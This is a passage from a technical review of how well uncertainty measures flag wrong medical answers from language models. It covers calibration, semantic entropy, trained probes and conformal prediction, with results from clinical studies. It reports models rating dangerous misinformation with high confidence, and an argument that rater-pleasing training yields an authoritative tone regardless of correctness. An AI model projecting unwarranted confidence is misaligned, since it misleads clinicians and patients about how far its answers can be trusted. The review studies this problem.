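Gemini 2.5 was second in accuracy but fifth in calibration, because it was overconfident. Calibration varied more by specialty than by model. Average calibration error ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, so a single figure for "medicine" would hide most of the variation. Each figure probably includes some noise, since 100 questions is a small sample and random variation raises measured calibration error.

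Calibration error is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. It does not count mistakes, so an error of 0.10 does not mean at least one "confidently wrong" recommendation in ten, which is how Boie and colleagues interpret it. A model that always states 80% confidence and is right 90% of the time has a calibration error of 0.10, and so does one that always states 90% and is right 80% of the time, although the second makes twice as many mistakes. The study does not report AUROC, so it is unclear whether the models stated lower confidence when they were wrong.

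Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, focused on dangerous mistakes. They generated 2,000 questions that patients might ask about 200 real radiology reports, then had GPT-4o mini, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer them and rate their own confidence from 1 to 10. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded the answers, and radiologists checked a sample of 1,200. Across the three models, 131 answers contained clinically significant misinformation. Grok rated all of its misinformed answers 8 or higher, compared with 93.8% for GPT-4o mini and 61.5% for Claude.

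These percentages would be more informative alongside the same figures for correct answers. If a model rates almost every answer at 8 or above, its ratings carry little information, but it is not unusually confident in its errors. Either way, a reader who relied on the ratings would have accepted most of the dangerous answers. Successors to all three models have since been released.

### Clinical tests of agreement

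*Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women's Health using Semantic Entropy* (Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct clinical test of semantic entropy. The researchers tested GPT-4o on questions from the membership examinations of Britain's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. The questions came from a private database, so they were probably not in GPT-4o's training data. The researchers rewrote 1,644 of them to require a short written answer and sampled ten answers to each.

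GPT-4o got about half the questions right. Semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.62 for perplexity, which measures how improbable an answer's words are, on average, under the model. Semantic entropy did slightly better on the first part of the examination (0.77), which mostly tests knowledge, than on the second (0.73), which mostly tests clinical reasoning.

Three specialists then examined the answers to 105 of the questions. The grouping had succeeded for only 30% of these questions, where success meant that all the answers in a group had the same meaning and no two groups shared a meaning. The number of groups still tracked accuracy closely. When all ten answers fell into one group, the specialists accepted the answer in 90% of cases, but when there were two groups, they accepted the answer from the larger one in only 11%. Faulty grouping evidently adds noise without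 removing the signal, because questions on which the answers really disagree still tend to produce more groups.

Two details suggest some caution about this success. When all ten answers fell into one group, the specialists accepted 90% of the answers the researchers chose by group size but only 57% of those they chose for lowest perplexity. If the ten answers really meant the same thing, the choice should not have mattered, so either some groups mixed different meanings or the marking was inconsistent. The study's automatic scoring also counted a question as wrong whenever two groups tied for largest, which builds in a link between disagreement and error.

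Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, compared stated confidence with agreement on the same cases. They gave four models 94 multiple-choice quiz cases with ultrasound images and ran each case 20 times. Every answer was one of five options, so they could group answers by letter without grouping errors. They also tried a combined score, which multiplies an option's share of the answers by the average confidence stated for it. If a model chooses option A in 12 of 20 runs with an average confidence of 80%, the combined score for A is $0.6 \times 80 = 48$.

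| Model | Accuracy of majority answer | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, agreement | AUROC, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72% | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 55% | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 47% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

The stated confidence in this table comes from the first run only, which is what a clinician would normally see. It was almost worthless for Gemini 3 Pro, where agreement worked well, but at least as good as agreement for Claude. With only 94 cases, the margins of error are wide (0.73 to 0.92 for Gemini's combined score), so the combined score's small advantage over agreement could be due to chance. GPT-4o shows the weakness of agreement most clearly. Its repeatability across runs was 0.77 to 0.79 (1 is perfect), higher than GPT-5's, yet its majority answer was wrong in more than half the cases.

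*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) has the broadest comparison, covering ten openly available models and 1,810 questions from eleven clinical specialties. Each written answer began with a choice between four options, and the researchers grouped ten answers per question by that choice. On all ten models, semantic entropy did best of the scores compared, while most single-answer methods performed poorly on both ranking and calibration. At a temperature of 1, AUROC ranged from 0.67 for Mistral-7B to 0.90 for a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

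Even an inaccurate model could have a high AUROC. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, answered only 42% of the questions correctly but had an AUROC of 0.87, because its answers varied more when it was wrong. OpenBioLLM-70B, a biomedical model, had the highest accuracy on questions about procedures and operations but the worst calibration and discrimination on them. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier. When Testoni and Calixto ran semantic entropy on GPT-4.1 and two smaller OpenAI models, accuracy and calibration were strong but discrimination was poor, sometimes worse than that of small open models. This may be an early sign of a wider problem, since a measure of randomness can detect little when a model makes few random mistakes.

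### The clustering critique

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* that this problem is built into the whole approach. Clustering means sorting items by similarity without being told the right groups. A program that clusters patients by their blood results can find three distinct groups, but the calculation doesn't show whether those groups correspond to diseases. Chen and colleagues write that the usual uncertainty scores similarly measure how consistent a model's outputs are with each other, without comparing them with the facts.

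The description is literally true of semantic entropy, whose second step is clustering. It also fits a family of methods that build a network in which each point is a sampled answer and the strength of each link reflects how similar two answers are. These methods estimate the number of distinct meanings from the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the network, a standard technique for finding clusters. The argument is weaker for P(true), which judges a single answer and does no grouping. Chen and colleagues support it with a plot of one model's internal states, where answers with high P(true) are separated from answers with low P(true), but almost any useful score would separate cases in some such plot. The critique still applies to P(true) because it requires only that a method work without being given the correct answers, as all these methods do.

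Chen and colleagues ran semantic entropy, a network method and P(true) on one dataset of science questions with the model Qwen2.5-32B, and compared the tenth of the questions that each method rated most doubtful. Any two methods flagged mostly different questions, which suggests that the three don't all measure the same quantity. Out of 1,000 questions, each method would flag 100. Semantic entropy and P(true) would have about 15 of these in common, semantic entropy and the network method 24, and the network method and P(true) 37. Two random lists of 100 would share about 10.

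This result comes from only one model and one dataset, and low overlap does not prove that the lists are bad. If a model makes hundreds of errors, two lists of 100 answers can both consist largely of errors and still differ. But in a hospital, low overlap would mean that the choice of method largely determines which patients' answers get rechecked.

### Belief and truth

One objection to the critique is that an uncertainty score is supposed to measure the model's belief, not the truth. On this view, if flawed training data has made a model confident in a false conclusion, a score of "certain" is correct, and the fault lies with the training. Chen and colleagues accept the distinction but reply that a score is useful for safety only if it separates right outputs from wrong ones. They add that researchers already judge these scores by AUROC against correct answers, and so treat them as measures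 of truth.

Both sides agree that the score measures the model's belief, so "the model is certain" should never be presented to clinicians as "this is probably right" unless someone has checked how the two are related. A hospital could do this by marking a sample of answers. On the obstetrics questions, for instance, it would find that roughly 90% of the unanimous answers were right. It could then use 90% as the estimated chance that a future unanimous answer to a similar question is right. But every unanimous answer would get the same estimate, including the one in ten that was wrong.

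### Whether agreement is a good enough proxy

A more practical objection is that consistent answers are usually correct, so the distinction between consistency and correctness hardly matters. The AUROCs of 0.76 in obstetrics and 0.90 for DeepSeek-R1 support this. Chen and colleagues reply that such averages come mostly from easy cases, in which the model's answers visibly vary when it is wrong, while the most dangerous errors recur across answers and go unnoticed.

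How far each side is right depends on what share of its errors a model repeats. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY measured this share in *From Tokens to Semantics* (September 2026). They sampled ten or more answers per question on seven datasets, using Llama 3.3 70B and three OpenAI models, the newest of which was GPT-5.4. Among the questions that a model answered with a hallucination, the sampled answers all fell into one meaning group in 39% to 99% of cases, depending on the dataset, which gives a semantic entropy of zero.

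Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 answers are wrong and a reviewer checks every answer with any disagreement behind it. At 39%, the reviewer would see 61 of the errors. At 99%, the reviewer would see one. The share also limits how well semantic entropy can rank answers. If a fraction $q$ of the errors has zero entropy, a right answer can at best tie with those, and a tie counts as half, so

$$\text{AUROC} \le (1-q) + \tfrac{1}{2}q = 1 - \tfrac{q}{2}$$

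The ceiling on AUROC is about 0.81 when $q$ is 39% and 0.51 when it is 99%. Both figures are for the case where every right answer is unanimous, so the real values will be lower. With GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62 on the seven datasets, which is close to guessing.

None of the datasets is clinical. The 39% comes from ambiguous general-knowledge questions, and the 99% from summaries of financial texts that the researchers had filled with similar names and figures. Pawar and colleagues converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and grouped answers whose lists were similar enough, instead of using an entailment model. Two sentences that differ in a single digit can have almost identical lists, so some of the "unanimous" errors may have come from answers that actually disagreed. A version of the score that keeps the degrees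 of similarity instead of forming groups did much better on the financial summaries with GPT-5.4 (0.75 against 0.49). The same risk exists in medicine, where doses of 5 mg and 50 mg differ by one digit.

Another way to find repeated errors is to ask questions that many people get wrong. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions designed around common misconceptions. With Qwen2-7B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58 and P(true) had 0.64. On three more ordinary datasets, P(true) reached 0.93 to 0.95 with the same model. The models tested are small and older, and the misconception questions were chosen to be hard. But medicine also has widely repeated errors and superseded advice, and these methods may perform poorly on questions about them too.

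Agreement among a model's answers is therefore a reasonable sign that they are correct when its errors are mostly random, but a poor one when the model has learned something false. A clinician usually cannot tell which situation applies, so agreement is not a good reason to stop checking, though disagreement is still a useful reason to check.

### Settings, ground truth and scale

Chen and colleagues also criticise the scores for depending on settings such as temperature, the number of answers and the threshold for grouping. Adjustable settings can help engineers suit a system to its purpose, and a hospital may legitimately choose how much doubt triggers a review, but the estimate of doubt should not change with an arbitrary setting. In obstetrics, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.2 had a modest effect, reducing the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.71. Pawar and colleagues found larger effects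 in opposite directions. When they raised the temperature from 0.5 to 1.2, the average AUROC of one family of detectors fell from 0.70 to 0.46 on one dataset and rose from 0.63 to 0.71 on another. Some reasoning models do not let users change the temperature. A hospital can therefore tune these scores, but it has to do so on its own questions and test again whenever the model changes.

Another defence of measuring consistency is that open-ended text often has no single correct version, so consistency is the only signal available at scale. Chen and colleagues reply that a treatment plan can vary in tone, but its dose is either safe or toxic. Their reply is convincing for doses, dates and test results, but less so for judgements such as how serious an omission is, on which even medically trained annotators often disagree.

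Some researchers expect larger models to solve the problem because they will be better calibrated, but the results so far are mixed. In the study by Boie and colleagues, GPT-5 was better calibrated than its two smaller versions, which supports this expectation for stated confidence. Chen and colleagues object that training a model to please human raters encourages an authoritative tone whether or not the content is right, and that a larger model's mistakes can be more coherent. The weak results of semantic entropy with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 are consistent with this objection. Better models make fewer errors, which may matter more to patients than any score, but the remaining errors could be harder to detect by asking the model again.

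### An error that came back

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the doctors Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, illustrates a repeated error with the case of a 60-year-old man with bromide poisoning, who came to hospital convinced that a neighbour was poisoning him. He had wanted to remove chloride from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. Bromide builds up in the body and can cause psychosis. When the doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer again included bromide, without a specific health warning.

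Someone who had repeated the question as a check might therefore have found the advice confirmed. But the case is weak evidence. The doctors never saw the man's conversation, so they could not know what he had asked, what he was told or which version of the model had replied. They did not sample and count many answers, so the semantic entropy is unknown. The statement may not even have been false, because bromide can replace chloride in some uses unrelated to food. The danger came from the missing context, which a check on whether the statement was true might not have caught. A single case also can't establish how often this happens, and the model is long out of date.

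### Detectors trained on labelled errors

The clustering critique does not apply to methods that learn from outputs that people have marked as right or wrong. Chen and colleagues recommend these methods, along with conformal prediction, tests that focus on confident errors, and checks of individual facts against outside sources.

One kind of trained detector is a probe, a small classifier that uses the numerical activity inside a language model as it processes an answer. On the misconception questions, where semantic entropy scored 0.58 with Qwen2-7B, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.94. The model's internal activity therefore carried information about correctness that did not show in its answers. With GPT-2, a much older model, training on 25 labeled examples gave 90% of the AUROC reached with the full dataset. But the probes were tested on answers that people had written in advance, and Cho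 and colleagues leave open whether probes would work as well on answers that a model writes itself.

The probes also transferred badly. Probes trained only on the misconception questions had an average AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets, which was no better than chance for several models. Training on several datasets at once raised this to 0.73 to 0.91 for models with at least 1 billion parameters. A hospital that trained a probe on drug questions could not assume it would work on imaging questions.

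Testoni and Calixto tried simpler clues from the intermediate steps that reasoning models write out before they answer, namely the length of this text, the number of questions in it and the number of times the word "Wait" appears. They fitted a formula to these measures on 40% of their questions, with the models' answers marked right or wrong, and tested it on the rest. The formula performed nearly as well as semantic entropy and needed one answer per question instead of ten, although for one of the two models it helped less in the rarer specialties.

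These detectors judge an answer as a whole. Xiao, Soni and Wang (2026), in *Reverse Probing*, developed one that points to individual words in a hospital discharge summary. It does not ask a model to write anything. Instead, it feeds an existing summary through a model twice, once together with the clinical record of the hospital stay and once without it. At each word, it compares the probabilities that the model assigns in the two cases:

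$$\text{gain} = \ln P(\text{word} \mid \text{record, earlier words}) - \ln P(\text{word} \mid \text{earlier words})$$

Suppose the summary tells a patient to continue taking metoprolol. If the record mentions the drug, the probability of "metoprolol" might rise from 0.02 without the record to 0.60 with it, a gain of 3.4 in natural-log probability. If the record never mentions the drug, the probability might stay at 0.02, a gain of zero. Reverse Probing combines this comparison with hundreds of other measurements, including the values for neighbouring words and how much attention the model gives the record. A conventional machine-learning classifier then learns from expert labels which patterns go with unsupported words.

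The labels came from two medical experts who had compared 200 summaries with the records and marked every unsupported passage. Half the summaries were by doctors and half by a language model. Unsupported text made up 7.3% of the doctors' summaries and 2.1% of the model's. Because such text is rare, Xiao and colleagues mainly report the area under the precision-recall curve, which rewards a detector for finding unsupported words without flagging many supported ones. Random flagging would score about 0.07 on the doctors' summaries and 0.02 on the model's.

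| Summaries | Model that reads them | Best of eight other methods | Reverse Probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by doctors | Mistral-7B | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| Written by doctors | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Written by a language model | Mistral-7B | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Written by a language model | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.18 | 0.19 |

Reverse Probing's large improvement is on summaries written by doctors. On AI-written summaries, which matter more for the safety of generative models, its advantage ranges from moderate to negligible. The comparison also puts semantic entropy at a disadvantage, because that method normally compares several answers to a question. There was no question here, so Xiao and colleagues had a model explain each sentence of the summary ten times and measured how much the explanations differed. Reverse Probing was faster, taking under 20 minutes for 100 summaries, while the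 methods that sample repeatedly took about seven hours.

The method works on finished text, so a hospital could use an open model to check summaries from a commercial one whose internal activity it cannot see. It would detect statements that lack support in the record, but some of these could be true, such as something the patient said in conversation. It could also miss a false statement that repeats a mistake in the record. Because it scores only the words that are present, it cannot flag an operation that the summary leaves out.

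The labels are the main constraint. A clinician has to check every statement in a discharge summary against the record, whereas an examination answer can be marked in a moment if there is an answer key. The 100 AI-written summaries contained only about 114 unsupported passages, which is few for a classifier that uses 454 or more measurements per word. Xiao and colleagues know of no other public collection of clinical summaries with labels this detailed, and both halves of theirs draw on records from a single hospital in Boston. They have not tested the detector on radiology reports or progress notes, and a hospital that wanted to use it on those documents would first need clinicians to mark a new set of errors.

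## Conformal prediction and the guarantee it gives

Conformal prediction builds sets of answers that contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It also needs labelled cases, but it uses them to set a threshold rather than to train a detector. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces the most widely used version, split conformal prediction, to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues. It is called "split" because some of the labelled cases are used to train the model and the rest, the calibration set, are used to set the threshold.

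### From past patients to a set of diagnoses

Suppose a model assigns a probability to each diagnosis that could explain a patient's chest pain. A hospital knows the final diagnosis of 99 past patients who were not in the model's training data. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the procedure in these steps:

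1. Score the calibration cases. For each past patient, take the probability $p$ that the model gave to the right diagnosis and compute the score $s = 1 - p$. A high score means that the model gave the right diagnosis little probability.
2. Find the threshold. Sort the $n$ scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. Here $\alpha$ is the error rate that the hospital will tolerate, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 cases and an error rate of 10%, the position is $100 \times 0.9 = 90$, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.
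3. Build the set. For a new patient, score every possible diagnosis in the same way and keep those whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Let the 90th smallest score be 0.85. A diagnosis then stays in the set if its probability is at least 0.15.

| Diagnosis for the new patient | Probability | Score | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | 0.55 | 0.45 | yes |
| Pneumonia | 0.25 | 0.75 | yes |
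| Pericarditis | 0.12 | 0.88 | no |
| Aortic dissection | 0.03 | 0.97 | no |

Other diagnoses share the remaining 0.05, so none of them passes either. The clinician sees "pulmonary embolism or pneumonia". The model's own probabilities for these two add up to only 80%. The 90% comes from the 99 past patients, because a threshold of 0.85 would have kept the right diagnosis for 90 of them.

The prediction set no longer includes aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery that can kill within hours. The method counts missing a dissection as no worse than missing pericarditis, which is usually much less dangerous. A clinician who took the set as a complete list of conditions to rule out would be misusing it.

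The "+1" in the second step is the finite-sample correction, which matters most when there are few cases. With ten calibration cases, the uncorrected threshold would be the ninth smallest score, and the sets would contain the right diagnosis only 9/11 (82%) of the time. The correction moves the threshold to the tenth score, which raises this to 10/11 (91%). With eight cases, the corrected threshold would be the ninth smallest of eight scores. No such score exists, so the set has to include every diagnosis.

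### What the guarantee averages over

Write $X_{\text{new}}$ for the new patient's data, $Y_{\text{new}}$ for the right diagnosis and $C(X_{\text{new}})$ for the set. The guarantee is

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\big(Y_{\text{new}} \in C(X_{\text{new}})\big) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

The upper bound also requires that no two scores are equal. With 99 calibration cases and a 10% error rate, coverage lies between 90% and 91%.

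This probability is an average over the choice of both the calibration patients and the new patient. Imagine many hospitals that each draw 99 past patients from the same population, compute a threshold and apply it to one new patient. The set would contain the right diagnosis in at least 90% of these hospitals. A single hospital that keeps reusing one threshold may get somewhat higher or lower coverage, especially if its calibration set is small. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) describes this problem as clinically important. Coverage can also be lower for some groups of patients than for others. So the 90% is not the probability that this particular patient has an embolism or pneumonia.

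The guarantee requires the 99 past patients and the new one to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally probable. Someone given the 100 records, shuffled and without dates, could only guess which one was new. Cases drawn at random from a single population meet this condition. The guarantee otherwise doesn't depend on how the data are distributed or how accurate the model is.

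The result follows from ranking the new patient's score for the right diagnosis together with the 99 calibration scores. If the cases are exchangeable and there are no ties, this score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (the lowest) to 100. The set contains the right diagnosis exactly when the score is among the lowest 90, which has a probability of 90/100. The argument doesn't require knowing the new patient's diagnosis.

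Medical data can easily violate the assumption. Two X-rays of one patient resemble each other more than X-rays of different patients, so a calibration set with several X-rays per patient may represent new patients poorly. In *Making Conformal Predictors Robust in Healthcare Settings*, Chatterjee, Razin and colleagues (2026) found that coverage fell well short of its target on brain-wave recordings from new patients.

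### A poor score still gets the guarantee

The quality of the score affects the size of the sets but not their coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even random numbers would work as scores. With 20 possible diagnoses and a 90% target, each set would then hold about 18 diagnoses picked at random. The sets would include the right diagnosis about 90% of the time but give the clinician almost no useful information. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* reports a milder version of this problem, in which the sets for cervical smears reliably covered the true class but often included unlikely ones too.

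Conformal prediction works with any score, including one based on agreement among a model's own answers. Ke (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees of Correctness Coverage for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, bases each option's score on how often the model chooses it. With this score, confident errors can make the prediction sets larger. If the model never chooses the right option for a question, that option gets the worst possible score, 1. If this happens on 15% of the calibration questions, the threshold for 90% coverage is also 1, and every set has to include all the options.

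If it happens on only 8% of the questions, the threshold may stay below 1 and the sets may be small. But the sets leave out the right answer for those 8%, which the guarantee allows because the hospital agreed to tolerate a 10% error rate.

### Sampling until one answer is acceptable

The third step of the procedure needs a list of candidates, and nobody can list every possible radiology report. Much recent research is about getting around this problem. Ashby, Nguyen and Luo, in *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, reviewed conformal methods for language models in general, including medical ones. They found no relevant work before 2023 and 106 studies by early 2026, with publications doubling from 2024 to 2025. Methods that rely on signals such as agreement among sampled answers tended to come closer to their target coverage, with smaller sets, than methods that use a model's internal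 probabilities, which the reviewers had expected to do best. The studies used different models and tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it is encouraging for hospitals that use commercial models, which often don't reveal their probabilities.

Ashby and colleagues also describe exchangeability as an approximation for language, because word order carries meaning. This affects methods that build a prediction set for each next word. When the unit is a whole question with its answer, the order of words within the answer is irrelevant, and only the questions need to be exchangeable.

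One way to handle free text is to let the model generate its own list of possible answers. *SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) first uses a calibration set of labelled questions to decide how many answers to sample. For each possible number of samples, it counts the questions for which none of the sampled answers is acceptable and computes an upper confidence bound on the true rate of such failures. It then chooses the smallest number whose bound is below a limit $\alpha$.

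Suppose the method draws ten samples per question, and for four of 200 questions none of the samples is acceptable. The observed failure rate is 2%, but the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 4.5%, which is within a limit of 5%. With five failures, the bound would be about 5.2%, so the method would have to draw more samples. If the bound still exceeds 5% at the largest permitted number of samples, the method gives no answers at that limit.

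A second stage removes doubtful answers from the sample, using a threshold that discards all the acceptable ones in at most a fraction $\beta$ of cases. A set can fail because sampling found nothing acceptable or because the filter threw it away, so the total failure rate is at most

$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)\beta = \alpha + \beta - \alpha\beta$$

With both limits at 5%, this comes to 9.75%. On a set of general-knowledge questions, five open models had observed rates between 7.7% and 8.9%.

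In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues (2026) tested two methods for building sets of sampled reports, Conformal Language Modeling (CLM) and SCOPE-Gen. They used MedGemma, a medical model with 27 billion parameters, to generate ten reports for each of 293 patients, and included only each patient's first examination to keep the data exchangeable. They calibrated both methods on 196 patients, using a program called CheXbert to label each generated report acceptable or not by comparing its findings with those in the original report. For the other 97 patients, two radiologists checked the generated reports against the images and rejected those with a clinically relevant finding wrong or missing.

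| Method | Target coverage | Sets with a report the radiologists accepted | Average reports per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLM | 70% | 75–76% | 9.6–9.9 |
| SCOPE-Gen | 70% | 67–68% | 4.7–5.0 |
| CLM | 55% | 67–77% | 8.1–10.0 |
| SCOPE-Gen | 55% | 53–54% | 2.0–2.2 |

The ranges cover two versions of each method. CLM reached its targets mainly by returning nearly every draft, and a radiologist who has to read ten drafts to find an acceptable one would write the report faster without them. SCOPE-Gen returned smaller sets but fell slightly short of the targets. All ten reports included an acceptable one for only 77% of patients, so no method of choosing among them could have reached 90%.

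The guarantee also didn't apply to the radiologists' verdicts. It concerned reports that CheXbert accepts, and CheXbert's scores showed no positive correlation with the radiologists' verdicts. One reason is that CheXbert treats the original report as correct, whereas the radiologists rejected 30 of the 97 originals. When Kontogeorgis and colleagues calibrated on the radiologists' verdicts instead, one version of SCOPE-Gen averaged 73% coverage against the 70% target, but needed 8.6 of the ten reports. The sets were large because the radiologists had accepted only 39.4% of the generated reports, and calibration can't make up for a model that seldom writes acceptable ones.

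### Deleting claims until the rest are true

Instead of offering several answers, a system can give one answer and remove its doubtful parts. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, build on a method by Mohri and Hashimoto that works as follows:

1. A language model splits each calibration answer into separate claims, and annotators mark each claim as true or false.
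2. A scoring function rates how likely each claim is to be true.
3. For each calibration answer, the method finds the lowest cut-off that removes every false claim.
4. It sorts these cut-offs, takes the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, and deletes every claim in a new answer that scores below it.

Suppose a calibration answer has four claims with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and only the one with 0.6 is false. The cut-off has to be just above 0.6, which also deletes the true claim with 0.4. If the calibration cases and the new one are exchangeable, the rank argument applies to the cut-offs just as it did to the chest-pain scores:

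$$P(\text{every remaining claim is true}) \ge 1-\alpha$$

Filtering claims to meet the guarantee also removes true ones. On medical questions at a 90% level, Mohri and Hashimoto's score kept only 24% of the claims on average. Cherian and colleagues raised this to 39% by learning the best combination of four scores. In *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) also kept substantially more claims at the chosen level by combining scores from several language models.

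Another option is to accept a weaker guarantee. When asked how often people need a shingles vaccine, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote a short paragraph about the age for vaccination and the timing of the two doses. Guaranteeing a 90% probability that no false claims remained required deleting almost all of it, while a 63% level preserved nearly everything. Cherian and colleagues let the level vary so that most answers keep at least 70% of their claims, and they report the level with each answer. The reported levels ranged from 50% to 85% and matched the observed rates well. But at 63%, more than a third of answers would still contain a false claim, which is a lot for medical advice.

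The guarantee also does not cover what the filter removes. An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. If the filter deleted only the sentence about the second dose of the shingles vaccine, the rest of the answer could be entirely true, and a patient relying on it could still miss that dose.

As with CheXbert, the guarantee depends on where the labels come from. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) filters answers built on retrieved documents and uses the language model GPT-5-nano to label the claims as true or false. The filter therefore guarantees agreement with GPT-5-nano, and someone still has to check how often GPT-5-nano is right.

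### Controlling other error rates

Coverage counts each case as a hit or a miss. A hospital may care more about a graded quantity, such as the share of a patient's abnormal findings that a set leaves out. *Conformal risk control* extends the method to any such loss, provided that it has a maximum and never rises when the set grows. If the loss is between 0 and 1 and $\hat{R}$ is its average over the $n$ calibration cases, the method picks the smallest sets for which

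$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R} + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The second term allows for the largest possible loss on the new patient. With 99 cases and a limit of 10%, the calibration losses can total at most nine. This matches the chest-pain example, where nine of the 99 scores were above the threshold.

Conformal risk control limits the average loss over many possible calibration sets. A hospital that calibrates only once may prefer *risk-controlling prediction sets*, which keep the loss below $\alpha$ for at least a stated share of possible calibration sets, say 95%. Ashby and colleagues note that these sets are typically more conservative.

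Some error rates don't always fall as the confidence threshold rises. One is the false discovery rate, the share of accepted items that are wrong. Suppose a system accepts ten extracted findings, and the only wrong one has the highest confidence. Raising the threshold until only two findings remain increases the false discovery rate from 10% to 50%. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) treats the rate of false claims in medical answers as an error rate of this kind.

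*Learn then Test* can handle such losses because it tests each candidate threshold separately. For each one, it starts from the hypothesis that the true risk is above $\alpha$ and calculates how surprising the calibration results would be if that were so. A simple version of this calculation, for an observed risk $\hat{R}$ below $\alpha$, is

$$p = e^{-2n(\alpha-\hat{R})^2}$$

The method accepts a threshold if its $p$ is small enough, and the cutoff for $p$ shrinks as more thresholds are tested. For example, a hospital might test ten thresholds on 1,000 labelled cases, with a risk limit of 10% and at most a 5% chance of accepting any threshold whose true risk exceeds that limit. Each threshold then needs a $p$ of at most $0.05/10 = 0.005$. An observed risk of 5% gives $p = 0.0067$, which fails even though 5% is only half the limit. An observed risk of 4% gives $p = 0.0007$, which passes.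 Angelopoulos and Bates also describe tests that can accept thresholds with observed risks closer to the limit.

### Extracting facts from drug labels and radiology reports

In *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, Shrestha and Kim (2026) used the language model GPT-4.1 to extract terms such as drug names and adverse events from 1,000 drug labels published by the US Food and Drug Administration. GPT-5-mini then checked each term against the label and fully confirmed 97.7% of the 110,664 terms that had a confidence score. The researchers used half the terms to choose a confidence threshold, and planned to have a person review terms that scored below it.

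With a single threshold for all terms and a 5% error limit, the system accepted everything, because the overall error rate was already only 2.3%. Separate thresholds for each section of the label gave very different results. The table shows the five largest sections.

| Section of the label | Terms | Sent for review | Accepted terms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse reactions | 63,442 | 0% | 98.7% |
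| Indications and usage | 34,895 | 0% | 97.9% |
| Drug interactions | 7,251 | 59.8% | 94.8% |
| Contraindications | 2,109 | 41.5% | 96.6% |
| Pediatric use | 1,954 | 100% | – |

GPT-4.1 got only 74.3% of the terms on pediatric use right and was overconfident about them, so no threshold could bring the error rate below 5%. The single threshold would have accepted all these terms, since they make up less than 2% of all terms.

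Radiology reports were harder. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick extracted findings and body parts from 100 chest X-ray reports that physicians had annotated. At an error limit of 5%, none of either model's output could be accepted without review. At 10%, 19.6% of Llama's output and 59.3% of GPT-4.1's needed review, although the two models extracted about equally well. Llama's confidence was a better guide to which of its extractions were wrong. With separate thresholds for each type of finding, everything that either model had labelled as an uncertain observation, such as a pneumonia that the radiologist "cannot exclude", needed review.

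Shrestha and Kim present the 10% limit on errors as a guarantee, but in the test half, 12.4% of the terms accepted from GPT-4.1 and 13.0% of those from Llama were wrong. Their rule picks the lowest threshold at which the error rate in the calibration half meets the limit. It does not correct for chance, and the theory they cite covers only losses that move in one direction as the threshold rises, whereas the false discovery rate can rise or fall. Learn then Test would have been a better fit, though it would probably have sent more terms for review. They also split individual terms at random, so terms from one document could end up in both halves. A hospital would process new documents, for which errors might be more frequent.

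The study is most useful for showing where automatic extraction is not ready. The 97.7% figure alone would have given a developer no reason to single out the section on children.

### Predicting early death in intensive care

Shah-Mohammadi, Millar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death*, applied conformal prediction to a yes-or-no question. They gave GPT-4o the notes from the first 24 hours of intensive care for patients with acute kidney failure and asked whether each patient was at risk of dying in hospital. Of 4,714 admissions, 19.3% had ended in death. The researchers removed most of the survivors to get equal numbers of deaths and survivors, which left 1,354 records, half for calibration and half for testing. They asked the question 30 times per patient and computed the scores from the probabilities GPT-4o gave to "yes"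 and "no".

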